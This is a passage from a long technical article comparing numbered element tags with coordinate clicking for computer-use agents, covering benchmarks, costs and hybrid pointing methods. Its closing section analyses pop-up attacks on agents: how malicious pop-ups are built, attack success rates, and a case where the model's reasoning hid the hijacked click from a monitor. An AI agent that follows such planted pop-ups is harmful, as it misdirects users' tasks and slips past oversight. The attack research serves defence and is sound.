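The agent may have stored a reference to the live element in the DOM. *WebVoyager* controls the browser through Selenium, a programming library that uses such references. To click an element, Selenium finds its current position, scrolls it into view if necessary and clicks its centre. If the element no longer exists or something else covers that point, Selenium reports an error. *WebVoyager* passes errors back to the model so that it can try again, but each retry uses up one of the agent's 15 steps.

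Other software stores only the box. In Windows Agent Arena, one command moves the pointer to the centre of the box with a given number, and another clicks wherever the pointer is. Neither command checks what is at that point. *OSWorld* takes its boxes from the accessibility tree, but its agents act through ordinary mouse and keyboard commands, so the software has to convert the chosen number into a screen position, and the click goes to that position rather than to the element in the tree.

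Unlike a stored point, a live reference still works when a growing banner pushes the kettles down the page. But it can fail on pages that reuse their elements when they sort or refresh a list. The reference then still leads to the same button, but the button now belongs to a different product.

### One click on the shopping page

Suppose a user asks for the cheapest kettle, and the agent uses a screen parser. The software captures the page at 1,280 × 720 pixels. The detector finds a button spanning 360 to 464 pixels across and 224 to 252 pixels down. The text recogniser reads "Add to basket" inside it, and the software merges the button and text boxes into one.

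The parser also reads the prices, which a DOM script would leave without numbers. If the nine elements keep the numbers they had before and the prices become 10 and 11, the candidate list includes these lines:

| Tag | Description | Location (left, top, right, bottom) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Add to basket | 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.35 |
| 9 | Add to basket | 0.64, 0.31, 0.72, 0.35 |
| 10 | £18 | 0.31, 0.28, 0.34, 0.30 |
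| 11 | £25 | 0.66, 0.28, 0.69, 0.30 |

To choose between tags 7 and 9, the model has to determine from the picture or the locations that £18 is directly above button 7. It then outputs a click on 7.

The software extracts the 7, looks up the stored box and calculates its centre:

x = (360 + 464) / 2 = 412
y = (224 + 252) / 2 = 238

The agent moves the pointer to (412, 238) and clicks. The operating system delivers the click to the browser, which passes it to the topmost element at that point, and the shop puts the steel kettle in the basket. The final command is the same as a coordinate agent's, but the coordinates come from the parser rather than the model.

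With a DOM script and Selenium, the model does almost the same thing. The script gets the button's outline from the browser instead of estimating it, and tag 7 maps to the button itself. In either case, the software then captures the new page and makes a new set of tags.

### What goes wrong without an attacker

As with photographs, the model has no number for anything the software misses. Elements outside the visible part of the page cause a similar problem. In one *VisualWebArena* task, the agent identified the right product but gave up when it didn't see the "add to cart" button, which was slightly further down the page.

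A box can also be the wrong size. Lu and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to click the word "MORE", but the text recogniser had put one box around a larger piece of text that included it. The software clicked the centre of that box, which was outside the link. Choosing a different tag wouldn't have helped, because no tagged box was centred on the link.

Accurate boxes can still overlap, because web pages nest elements. If a whole product panel is a link and contains a button, both get a tag, and a click on the panel's stored centre may hit the button instead. Two tags on the same button do less harm, because either works, but they crowd the picture and lengthen the list.

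Descriptions fail in other ways. On a phone screen with seven alarms, OmniParser found seven similar switches, and GPT-4V could not pick number 27, the switch for the 7:30 alarm. In another case, the model had to click an icon with three dots to find more information. OmniParser found the icon but described it as "a loading or buffering indicator". The description model sees each icon cut out of the screenshot, without its surroundings, and three dots can mean either "more" or "loading".

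A tag can hide part of the element it labels. *WebVoyager* puts tags in the top left corner of each element, and Windows Agent Arena puts them in the bottom right. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (2025), most are inside the box at the top. On a button 28 pixels high, a readable number inside the box can cover most of a short word. The candidate list usually still includes the word, and Windows Agent Arena also sends the model a screenshot without tags. But if a tag covers a price inside a product photo, a DOM script has no text to put in the list, and a model that receives only the tagged screenshot can't read the price.

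Models also mistake other numbers on the screen for tags. *WebVoyager*'s agent sometimes did this with calendar dates, and it also confused neighbouring elements. In one flight search, it tried to select 22 January but selected 22 December. *WebVoyager* attributes 24.8% of the failures in a sample of 300 tasks to visual grounding problems, which include these mistakes and others, such as misread formulas. The instructions in Windows Agent Arena warn the model not to mistake numbered lists and slide numbers for tags.

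Invisible elements can get tags when the software relies on a record of the page that differs from what is on screen. Suppose a cookie notice covers the two kettles. Their buttons are still in the DOM, and a script that doesn't check for covering elements will draw tags 7 and 9 on top of the notice. If the model chooses 7, Selenium reports that something is in the way, but an agent that uses stored positions clicks the notice. *OSWorld*'s visibility filter should remove many such tags, but if it counts an element as visible whenever a program has marked it as showing, covered elements will often get through.

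Each number is valid for only one observation. Han and colleagues point out that the same number can lead to a different element when a page reloads, because its contents may load in another order. *WebVoyager* keeps all of the model's past thoughts and actions but only the three most recent observations, so after a few more steps the history still contains "Click [7]" but no longer includes the screenshot that showed what 7 was. The model can then work out what 7 meant only if it named the element in its reasoning at the time.

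Some actions have no element to tag. The WebVoyager agent can't drag at all. *WebVoyager* explains that a drag can cover any distance, so the model can't choose the distance from a fixed list. In Windows Agent Arena, the model needs coordinates to drag or to click on empty space. In one example from its instructions, the recipient field of an email has no tag, so the model finds the word "To" and gives a point to the right of it. One of the benchmark's tasks is to draw a red circle in Paint. The drawing area could have a tag, but the agent has to give the points along the circle as coordinates. The instructions tell the model to use coordinates rarely because they are highly inaccurate.

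## Tags compared with coordinates: accuracy, coverage and cost

Windows Agent Arena warned in 2024 that coordinates were highly inaccurate, but by autumn 2026, agents that worked from screenshots and clicked by coordinate scored above people on OSWorld, the desktop test. Some developers still number the elements. Whether that helps depends on how well the model can point, how many elements the software finds, and how much time and text the tags add.

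### One tag in nine or one pixel in 921,600

The example shopping page has nine tags and measures 1,280 × 720 pixels. Button 7 is 104 pixels wide and 28 high, so a model guessing at random would hit it about once in 316 attempts by choosing a pixel, compared with once in nine by choosing a tag. Tags make the model's task much easier only because other software has already found the button.

A simple model of one click shows the trade-off. Assume the agent knows which element it wants. Let c be the share of wanted elements that the software tags with a usable box, s the share of those for which the model names the right tag, and q the share of coordinate answers that land on the wanted element. Tags then give the better result when

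c × s > q

Suppose the software tags 90% of the wanted elements (c) and the model picks the right tag for 95% of those (s). The model then hits 85.5% of its targets. Tags would help a model that hits 70% of its targets by coordinate (q), but hurt one that hits 92%. A stronger model can raise s and q but not c, because the software places the tags before the model sees the screen. Even a model that never picks a wrong tag would hit only 90% of its targets here.

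All three values depend on the screen. On a well-built web page, c can be close to 1, but a DOM script finds nothing inside a canvas. Crowded screens lower s because the tags cover more of the picture and there are more candidates. Small targets lower q but make little difference to choosing a tag, provided the software finds them.

### The comparisons of 2024

Koh and colleagues ran the same GPT-4V agent on the 910 tasks in VisualWebArena with and without tags on the screenshot. It completed 16.37% of the tasks with tags and 15.05% without, a difference of 12 tasks. The gain came from the forum, where it completed ten more tasks, and the classified-ads site, where it completed four more. It completed two fewer on the shopping site. Gemini Pro did slightly worse with tags, completing 5.71% of the tasks compared with 6.04% without.

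These results provide little evidence about coordinates, because neither version of the agent used them. The experiment measured only the effect of drawing the numbers on the image. Without tags on the image, the model still received a text list with a number for every element and answered with one of those numbers.

OSWorld did include coordinates. Its 369 tasks were run with four kinds of input. The scores below are the percentages of tasks completed. In the first row, the GPT-4V column shows the score for text-only GPT-4.

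| Input | Form of the answer | GPT-4V | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree as text | Coordinates | 12.24 | 11.36 |
| Screenshot | Coordinates | 5.26 | 5.03 |
| Screenshot and tree | Coordinates | 12.17 | 11.21 |
| Tagged screenshot and list of elements | Tag | 11.77 | 4.59 |

Both models did badly with only a screenshot. With the tree, they still answered in coordinates but did more than twice as well. The tree gives each element's position as text, so the models could copy or calculate coordinates instead of estimating them from the image. They could therefore write usable coordinates when given the numbers, and estimating positions from the image was probably a weak point. The tree also told them what each element was, which may also have helped.

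GPT-4V scored nearly the same with tags as with the tree and the screenshot together, but GPT-4o lost more than half of its score with tags from the same software. OSWorld cites the density of desktop screens and tasks that need a position inside an element, which a tag can't give. These explanations fit the overall results, but they don't explain why GPT-4o's score fell so much more than GPT-4V's.

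SeeAct, a web agent that Zheng, Gou and colleagues introduced in 2024, separated planning an action from grounding it in a specific page element. GPT-4V first described the next action in words. When people carried out its descriptions by hand on live websites, it completed 51.1% of the tasks. The researchers then tried three automatic ways to find the element: matching a description of its attributes against the page's code, offering the candidates as a multiple-choice list in text, and drawing labelled boxes on the screenshot. The text list worked best. With the labelled boxes, GPT-4V often chose the wrong label for the element it wanted, particularly where many boxes were close together.

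Later that year, several of the same researchers argued for coordinates with UGround, a model that takes a screenshot and a description such as "the red button at the top right" and returns a point. They said page code is often noisy or incomplete, makes the input longer and takes time to extract. They trained UGround on about 10 million elements from 1.3 million screenshots. On recorded web tasks, with GPT-4 writing the descriptions, the agent picked the right element 44.8% of the time with UGround, compared with 42.3% with SeeAct's text list and 25.6% with labelled boxes. UGround's ability to work from only the image matters more than its small lead over the text list.

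### Why the results disagree

The studies compared tags with different alternatives. VisualWebArena's alternative was a numbered list, so removing the marks from the image reduced the model's performance only slightly. In OSWorld's screenshot setting, the model had to estimate coordinates unaided, which it had never been trained to do. UGround got its coordinates from a second model trained on millions of examples.

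The source and density of the tags differed too. Koh and colleagues used a script to tag three websites they controlled. OSWorld's tags came from the accessibility trees of a whole desktop, which are incomplete. SeeAct worked on ordinary websites, where more boxes have to fit on the page.

In the test by Lu and colleagues, GPT-4V also did much better when it received OmniParser's description of each tag than when it received numbers alone. SeeAct's text list has the same advantage. With a number on the picture, the model has to read a small digit and work out which element it belongs to, whereas a list entry gives the label and the element together. Much of the benefit people attribute to Set-of-Mark prompting may therefore come from the candidate list.

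### How models learned to point

ScreenSpot-Pro tests how well a model locates controls, the part of the task that used to favour tags. The model receives a high-resolution screenshot of professional software, such as a design or engineering program, and must give the position of one control. The targets cover 0.07% of the screen on average, compared with 0.32% for the button on the shopping page. When the test appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 18.9%.

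In February 2025, Microsoft reported that GPT-4o scored 0.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro by itself and 39.6% with the second version of OmniParser. GPT-4o could rarely point to the targets by itself, so tags helped a lot even though the parser missed many targets.

In *PixelOne*, Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured several newer open models on their own machines. An answer counts as correct if the point lies inside the target's box. The times are averages over four tests. ScreenSpot-V2 is an easier test with larger targets.

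| Model | How it gives a position | ScreenSpot-V2 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | Seconds per target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-2-9B | Writes coordinates | 96.2 | 72.0 | 0.58 |
| PixelOne-Pro-35B | Picks a patch, then a pixel | 94.5 | 72.0 | 0.43 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | Writes coordinates | 94.0 | 69.6 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, a general model | Writes coordinates | 93.7 | 60.0 | 2.32 |
| GUI-Decisions-31B | Picks from fixed positions | 88.7 | 12.0 | 0.14 |

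UI-Venus-2 has 9 billion parameters, so this ability no longer requires a very large model. The general Qwen model also scores far above the best result of early 2025, even though Tian and colleagues did not train it further for interfaces. But the two leading models in the table still miss more than a quarter of the targets.

The improvement came largely from training on pointing examples. Each example contains a screenshot, a description and the correct position, and developers can produce them in bulk. Microsoft trained its Fara-1.5 models on 170,000 of these, along with a much larger number of recorded web actions. Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Fara-1.5* that instructions phrased as goals worked better than bare commands. They trained the model on "increase the quantity by one" instead of "click on plus", and had it write that it needed the plus icon.

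The Hunyuan AI Data Team (2026), in *AutoGUIWorld*, used an image generator to create screenshots for 79,266 training steps in programs that the team never installed. A separate model found each target and supplied its centre as the position to learn. After training on these steps, a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters improved its average OSWorld score from 33.0% to 40.8%. The steps also teach planning, so better pointing accounts for only part of the gain.

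Scores for complete tasks have risen even further. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models from 2026 score between 78.7% and 86.1% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. The human score is 72.4%. In their own runs, Aggarwal and colleagues gave agents plain screenshots of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels and let them act only with the mouse and keyboard. GPT-6 Astra, on its low reasoning setting, averaged 90.8%, including credit for partly finished tasks, on a selection of 50 tasks that closely tracks the full set.

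In 2024, GPT-4V scored 5.26% from screenshots on the original version of the test. The increase since then shows that an agent can do very well on this test without tags. It doesn't show that coordinates now beat tags, because models have become better at planning as well as pointing.

Success on OSWorld's Ubuntu desktop doesn't carry over to every platform. In *OS-Omni*, all three leading models tested beat people on Linux, but the best results on iOS and macOS were 33.5 and 25.6 percentage points below the human scores. Some of the failures were unrelated to pointing, so tags would not have prevented them. In a banking task, an agent submitted the same transfer twice, and in a travel task, another made five bookings but duplicated one and left one out.

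### Both methods on the same models

*GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) compares the two methods more directly, because each model used both. The paper uses the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player sees a bomb covered in puzzles and the other has the manual. The game was mainly a test of cooperation, but the paper also measures whether a model could find the right control. Each model was given an instruction such as "click on the first wire". In one version, the picture had a letter on every control and the model answered with a letter. In the other, the picture had no added letters and the model answered with coordinates.

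| Model | Correct with marks (%) | Correct with coordinates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.9 | 68.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6 | 44.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.4 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 76.8 | 49.4 |
| InternVL 3.5 38B | 53.7 | 29.6 |
| Average | 75.1 | 39.4 |

Every model scored higher with marks than with coordinates, often by a wide margin. Gemini's score dropped the least with coordinates, and its errors were concentrated in the three wire puzzles, where the controls are narrow. On the simplest of these, the five models averaged 62.9% with marks and 12.5% with coordinates.

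The result was the opposite on one puzzle, "Who's On First", which has six buttons with a word on each. Four of the five models did better with coordinates than with marks, and Gemini's accuracy rose from 53.7% to 96.3%. GPT-5.2 was the exception, with 68.5% for marks and 1.9% for coordinates. A likely reason for the other models' results is that the word already identifies the button and the button is large enough to hit easily, so the letter only adds a second piece of text that the model has to connect with the first.

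Parekh and colleagues read GPT-5.2's overall score of 4.5% as a weakness in spatial grounding, but the model may also have misunderstood the coordinate format. Coordinates can count pixels, run from 0 to 1,000 or run from 0 to 1, and a model that uses the wrong scale will miss almost every target even if it locates them correctly. In *MM-THEBench* (2026), some models that did well on other visual tasks scored very low on interface questions, partly because they copied the placeholder "[y1, x1, y2, x2]" instead of filling in numbers. The test accepted either pixel or relative coordinates, but an answer without numbers was neither. Tags avoid the scale problem because a label such as "B" refers to the same element whatever the coordinate scale.

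The marks in this test were also better than most agents are likely to get. The game itself supplied the exact outline of every control, so every target had a mark and c in the earlier formula was 1. If a parser had found only 80% of the controls, Gemini's score with marks would have fallen from 83.9% to about 67%, slightly below its score with coordinates. Claude's would have fallen to about 64%, still well above the 44.6% it scored with coordinates.

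The researchers used letters for the game's marks because numbers led to mistakes on puzzles full of digits. They also kept each label in the same place relative to its puzzle and matched its colour to the control's where colour mattered. Even so, InternVL once confused a mark's colour with the button's and gave its partner the wrong colour.

None of the five models is from the newest generation, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum. The result is good evidence that marks still helped capable models in early 2026 when the targets were narrow and the marks were complete, but weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra on an office desktop.

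After this test, Parekh and colleagues used marks for the whole benchmark so that poor aim would not hide other abilities. Their software also accepts coordinates, and they describe marks as an option for models that can't produce coordinates. Finding the right control was only a small part of the problem, since even with marks, no model defused a full bomb in real time. When the researchers reduced each bomb to one puzzle and stopped the clock while the models were generating responses, the average success rate was 24.4%.

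### Whole agents side by side

Awadallah and colleagues compared complete web agents. Their Fara-1.5 models receive up to three recent screenshots and a shortened page address, and they click by coordinate. In the rival agents, OpenAI's GPT-5 or o3 chose among tags made from the accessibility tree.

| Agent | Method | WebVoyager tasks (%) | Online-Mind2Web tasks (%) | WebTailBench tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
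| GPT-5 | Tags | 90.6 | 57.7 | 45.1 |
| o3 | Tags | 79.3 | 55.4 | 35.0 |
| Fara-1.5, 27 billion parameters | Coordinates | 89.3 | 72.3 | 40.2 |
| Fara-1.5, 4 billion parameters | Coordinates | 80.8 | 57.3 | 27.4 |

Which system scores higher depends on the test. GPT-5 with tags leads narrowly on WebVoyager and by almost 5 points on WebTailBench, a collection of less common web tasks. On Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites, the larger Fara model leads by 14.6 points, and the smallest Fara model nearly matches GPT-5.

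The comparison can't isolate the effect of tags. Fara had trained on web tasks, while GPT-5 was a general model that the researchers hadn't specifically prepared for them. The agents also had different tools, and the judges varied between tests. The table does show that a good model can complete nine out of ten WebVoyager tasks with tags, and that a small model can compete without them.

### What the two methods cost

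Tags mostly add to the model's input. The 62 elements on Aichberger and colleagues' Bluesky page added about 1,700 tokens of text, or roughly 27 each. The model has to process such text again whenever the agent observes a new page, even if the agent needs only one button. A parser also delays the model's start. Microsoft reports that the second version of OmniParser takes about 0.6 seconds per screenshot on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. A DOM script avoids most of that delay because the browser has already computed the elements' bounding boxes.

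Coordinates take more tokens to write than tags, and so more time, because a model normally writes one token after another. *GUI-PRISM* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured the output length and time for coordinates on ScreenSpot-V2. Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 45.5 tokens and took 3.1 seconds to give one position, because its answer included field names and punctuation as well as the numbers. UI-Venus-1.5, a specialist model of similar size, needed 10.7 tokens and 1.4 seconds. Another model, which reasoned at length before answering, wrote 202.6 tokens, took 12.3 seconds and was less accurate than either. Using a tag instead of coordinates shortens the output only slightly if the model writes the same surrounding text.

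Tags can also save money on images. The software can find elements at full resolution and then send the model a smaller picture, since the model no longer has to estimate coordinates. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shrinks a 1,920 × 1,080 screen to 768 × 432, which leaves 16% of the pixels. It relies on earlier findings, including those of Kaesberg and colleagues, that marks keep grounding accurate at lower resolution. Any text the model needs must still be legible in the smaller image.

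These savings matter less when other delays are much longer. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, typical software takes 2 to 3 seconds to perform an action and return a new screenshot. On its low setting, GPT-6 Astra averaged 89.5 seconds per OSWorld task.

Repeated mistakes can add more time to a task than slow answers do. Gemini 3 Flash Preview took 492 seconds per task on low reasoning effort and 268 on medium, although it wrote far more tokens on medium. On low effort it repeated actions that didn't work and needed 56 steps, compared with 32.5 on medium. A method that saves half a second per click but misses more often can make the task slower.

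### Picking a place without writing numbers

Several systems from 2026 combine the two approaches. The model chooses from a set of options, as it does with tags, but the options cover the whole screen, so no element is left out.

PixelOne divides the screenshot into squares of 32 × 32 pixels, which are the pieces in which its model already processes images. A full-HD screen has 2,040 of them. The model reads the image and the instruction once and gives every square a score. It selects the square with the highest score, and a small additional component then scores the pixels within it:

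j* = the square j with the highest score aⱼ
k* = the pixel k in square j* with the highest score zⱼ*ₖ

The click goes to pixel k*. The model never writes "412" or "238", and no parser has to know that a button exists.

Choosing a square is difficult for a model that has only learned to choose between written answers, so Tian and colleagues first trained a slower teacher model. The teacher divides the screenshot into a 4 × 4 grid, answers which row and column contain the target, keeps the two best cells, and repeats the process in enlarged views with an 8 × 8 grid. Three rounds narrow the search to a small area. PixelOne starts from the teacher's weights and learns to reproduce its preferences without the search. In a controlled test with the 4-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy by 12.2 percentage points.

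The last step needed a new training target. Suppose ten pixels inside a button each have a probability of 9%, and one pixel outside has 10%. The model has put 90% of the probability on the button, but the highest-scoring pixel is outside it, so the click misses. Tian and colleagues trained the model so that at least some of the right pixels score higher than every wrong one in the same square. On ScreenSpot-Pro, this raised the larger model's accuracy by 4.1 points.

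The options must also be fine enough to separate small targets. GUI-Decisions chooses from a fixed set of horizontal and vertical positions on a scaled-down screenshot. It is the fastest model in the table above and does reasonably well on large targets, but its score drops from 88.7% to 12.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro. On a large display, each position covers more pixels, and shrinking the image removes detail the model needs to recognise a small control.

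GUI-PRISM applies the same idea to the whole action. It first predicts the type of action, such as a click or a scroll, then the horizontal position, then the vertical position, and generates text only when the action requires typing. It scores 95.1% on ScreenSpot-V2 and takes 0.8 seconds per target, compared with 92.8% and 3.1 seconds for Qwen3-VL-8B.

Other "decision models" choose from actions that the agent's software has prepared, so they have the same limits as tags. Tang and colleagues tested two on web tasks and games that keep changing while the model is choosing an action. Jev 1.13 took 0.47 seconds per decision and OpenAI Decisions took 1.13 seconds, but neither completed more than 16% of the tasks in any run. GPT-6 Astra took about 4 seconds per decision on its high setting and completed 42% to 44% of the tasks. Jev couldn't take screenshots as input and attempted only the web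 tasks, for which it received a text description of the page.

### Where numbered elements remain in use

Most tools that still number elements work in a browser, where a good record of the page is usually available. Playwright MCP, Microsoft's software for connecting models to a browser, sends the accessibility tree as text and gives each element a short reference, so the model doesn't need to see the page. Developers have to switch on coordinate actions separately. The open-source library browser-use numbers the interactive elements from the DOM and can draw those numbers on the screenshot, continuing the method used by the agents in VisualWebArena and *WebVoyager*. Anthropic's browser tool accepts coordinates as well as its text references.

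In the general computer-use interfaces from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which also have to cover desktop programs, the model gives coordinates. Google's models use a scale from 0 to 999 on each axis, whatever the screen size, and the developer's software converts the coordinates into pixels.

Many newer agents can act on either an element or a position. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes a family of open models that do this on the web, where they see a screenshot and DOM information. On the desktop, they get only screenshots and use the mouse and keyboard. An experimental version picks common actions directly from a set of options and writes text only for open-ended answers. On web tasks that both versions completed, it was 2.3 times faster on average.

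Realtime-Bench has the most detailed mix of marks and coordinates. Tang and colleagues wanted to test whether models act in time, so they supplied marks to keep poor aim from limiting the score. An ordinary button gets a mark for a single point. A larger area, such as a drawing surface, gets a mark for a region, and the model can add a position inside it on a scale from 0 to 1,000. An agent could use this to draw the red circle in Paint that a plain tag couldn't handle. If no mark fits, the model can use whole-screen coordinates.

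## Pop-up attacks: does the attacker need to know the tag number?

An attacker who wants an agent that uses numbered tags to click an advert seems to need the advert's number, which the agent's software assigns only when it observes the page. On the example shopping page, the advert has tag 5, but one more link before it in the page's code would make it 6. An attacker could run an open-source agent on the same page and note the number, but the number may be different for a user who sees a cookie notice or other recommendations.

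In November 2024, Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective a pop-up attack is when the attacker doesn't know the tag number. For agents that use tags, the difference was small if the rest of the pop-up was convincing. The software numbers the pop-up along with everything else on the screen, so the model can read the number even if the attacker doesn't know it.

### Four parts of a pop-up

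Zhang and colleagues use "pop-up" for any clickable malicious image on the screen, including an advert or a picture in an email. By default, the attacker knows everything needed to write a convincing pop-up, including its tag number. The researchers then removed one piece of this knowledge at a time.

The researchers didn't try to hide the pop-ups from people. They argue that an agent should ignore the pop-ups because an experienced user would, and that a user who has handed over a task may not be watching the screen.

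Each pop-up has four parts:

- The **attention hook** is a headline of a few words. By default, a language model shortens the user's request into a phrase, so if the user wants to rename a browser profile, the headline mentions that change.
- The **instruction** tells the agent where to click, by tag or by coordinates.
- The **information banner** is a strip along the bottom. By default it reads "OK", which makes the pop-up look like a button.
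- The **alt descriptor** is the pop-up's text in the accessibility tree. It reaches a tagged agent through the candidate list and by default repeats the headline and the instruction.

### How the test worked

The researchers used 50 tasks from OSWorld, with a limit of 15 steps, and 72 from VisualWebArena, with a limit of 30. Both sets contain easy tasks. They tested tagged agents on both benchmarks, and on OSWorld they also tested agents that saw only the screenshot and clicked by coordinate. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

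The experiment changed the agent's observation without changing the page. At each step, the software found the largest empty area on the screen and, if there was enough room, drew a pop-up inside it at a random position and size. For agents that used tags, it also gave the pop-up a random tag number and added an entry to the candidate list. On a real page, the agent's software could fail to tag an advert. This should be rare, because most adverts are links, but it could not happen in the experiment.

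Clicking the pop-up had no effect, and the agent went on to its next step. The attack success rate (ASR) here counts steps, so an agent that got stuck and clicked pop-ups ten times in a row added ten successes. In a real attack, however, the first click could have opened a malicious site.

When the attacker knew everything, tags made almost no difference on OSWorld. Averaged over the five models, ASR was 93.0% for screenshot agents and 92.4% for tagged ones. For tagged agents on VisualWebArena, it was 73.1%.

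The two kinds of OSWorld agent differed in ability, though. Without pop-ups, GPT-4 Turbo completed 18% of the tasks from screenshots and 52% with tags. With pop-ups, it completed 2% and 8%, respectively. A weak agent without a clear next step may be easier to distract, so small differences in ASR between the two kinds are weak evidence about the effect of tags.

### With and without the number

In the most relevant tests, Zhang and colleagues changed only the pop-up's instruction. They used GPT-4 Turbo on OSWorld and GPT-4o on VisualWebArena. The figures are attack success rates (ASR) in percent.

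| What the instruction gives | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, tags | VisualWebArena, tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pop-up's own tag | – | 96.1 | 62.1 |
| The pop-up's coordinates | 93.3 | 91.8 | 49.3 |
| Only "click here" | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| A random target | 11.8 | 13.7 | 4.1 |

The random target was a screen position on OSWorld and a tag on VisualWebArena.

When the pop-up said only "click here" and left out the tag number, the attack success rate fell by 3.7 percentage points on VisualWebArena. It fell by 23.3 points on OSWorld, though the agent still clicked in almost three quarters of the steps. But for the screenshot agent, leaving the coordinates out of the pop-up cut the attack success rate from 93.3% to 11.3%.

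To follow a pop-up's instruction to "click here", an agent that uses tags only has to read the pop-up's number and repeat it. An agent that works from a plain screenshot has to estimate the pop-up's position, which general models did badly in 2024. Tags therefore helped these models click an attacker's pop-up as well as legitimate targets.

The coordinate row supports this explanation. VisualWebArena's agents can answer only with a tag, so GPT-4o could not use the coordinates printed on the pop-up. It still clicked the pop-up in 49.3% of the steps, presumably after reading the pop-up's tag number from the screen.

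The pop-up's tag was random throughout these tests, so randomising the numbers would not by itself stop an attack of this kind.

### Guessing one tag among K

An attacker who insists on naming a number has to guess. Suppose the screen has K tags, including the pop-up's, and the attacker picks one at random. The chance of picking the right one is 1/K. The agent doesn't always obey, so let f be the share of steps in which it clicks the tag that the pop-up names. Then

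ASR = f / K

When the number was right, GPT-4o clicked it in 62.1% of steps. If it followed wrong numbers just as often, the 4.1% in the last row implies about 15 tags (62.1 / 4.1 ≈ 15), which fits the researchers' remark that at least ten tags were usually visible. On the example shopping page, with a pop-up as the tenth tag, the attack would succeed in 6.2% of steps. On the Bluesky page with 62 elements, it would succeed in about 1%.

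Low rates add up over a long task. If the attacker has a 4.1% chance at each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one click in ten steps is

1 − (1 − 0.041)¹⁰ ≈ 34%

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted whole tasks. When fewer than a fifth of the steps ended in a click on the pop-up, the share of tasks with at least one such click was usually several times higher than the share of steps.

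The chance that random coordinates land on the pop-up depends on its size, not on the number of elements. The largest pop-up in the study measured 960 × 540 pixels, a quarter of a full-HD screen, and most were smaller. The measured rates of 11.8% and 13.7% are plausible for pop-ups of these sizes.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt the agent doesn't need to know the pop-up's tag number. GPT-4o completed 63.9% of its VisualWebArena tasks without pop-ups, 45.8% when the pop-up gave its own tag number, and 34.7% when it gave a random one. Every wrong number belonged to some other element on the page, so the agent clicked links and buttons unrelated to its task and then had trouble finding its way back.

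### Knowing the user's task

The pop-up's headline mattered more than the tag number. Zhang and colleagues replaced the headline's summary of the user's request with either a fake virus alert or a guess at the request, which GPT-4o made from the text of the accessibility tree.

| Headline | OSWorld, screenshot only (%) | OSWorld, tags (%) | VisualWebArena, tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the real request | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
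| Fake virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Guess at the request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |

In the VisualWebArena column, all three pop-ups gave the correct tag. An attacker who knew the tag but had to guess the task succeeded in 8.0% of the steps, while one who knew the task but wrote only "click here" succeeded in 58.4%. On OSWorld, the instruction gave coordinates instead of a tag, and the corresponding rates for tagged agents were 34.4% and 72.8%. The researchers did not test a pop-up that lacked both the task and the tag or coordinates.

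A headline that repeats the user's request makes the click look like the next step of the task. The agents' written reasoning is consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues read 50 samples from successful attacks on each kind of OSWorld agent. Tagged agents mentioned the headline in 62% of samples and the "OK" banner in 6%, while screenshot agents mentioned the headline in 2% and the banner in 52%. Tagged agents receive the headline twice, in the picture and in the candidate list, which may be why it influences them more. If their safety training responds mainly to text, this may also be why the virus alert worked so much worse on them.

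The model's reasoning didn't always reveal the attack. In one flight search, the model wrote that it would click the "From" field, then gave coordinates taken from the pop-up. A monitor that checked only the reasoning would have allowed that step.

Most attackers can't read the user's request, but some can make a good guess. An advertiser who pays a shop to appear in searches for "kettle" already knows most of the task. Zhang and colleagues expected that better guesses, based on a user's profile or browsing history, would also raise the attack's success rate. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) models a better-informed attacker. It generates each pop-up from the agent's three most recent screenshots, which an ordinary advertiser can't see.

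Even a perfect summary failed on certain requests. When the user wanted a fact that was already on the page, the agent tended to report it and stop. When the request named a familiar tool, such as the terminal, the agent tended to type commands for that tool and ignore the pop-up.

### Words, labels and size

The other changes separate the effect of the words from that of an extra object on the screen. The figures are ASR in percent.

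| Version of the pop-up | OSWorld, screenshot only | OSWorld, tags | VisualWebArena, tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| No text at all | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| Empty alt text | – | 68.1 | 42.9 |
| Alt text marked as an advertisement | – | 77.1 | 56.9 |

Agents almost never clicked a blank pop-up, so a tag alone isn't enough to attract a click. The pop-up's size mattered little as long as the model could read the text.

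Removing the pop-up's alt text from the candidate list lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 23.7 points on OSWorld and 19.2 on VisualWebArena. Other attacks rely entirely on this text, but here the agent still clicked in 68.1% and 42.9% of the steps, respectively, based on the picture alone. Keeping the malicious alt text but labelling it as an advertisement protected the agent less than removing it. Listing the pop-up as an ordinary, non-clickable item instead of a clickable one lowered ASR by less than 3 points.

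Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" in the banner lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on OSWorld to 66.5% for the screenshot agent and 77.9% for the tagged agent. Rules requiring ads to be labeled would therefore help somewhat, but real labels are often in small print, which a model may miss.

### Attackers who know neither the number nor the task

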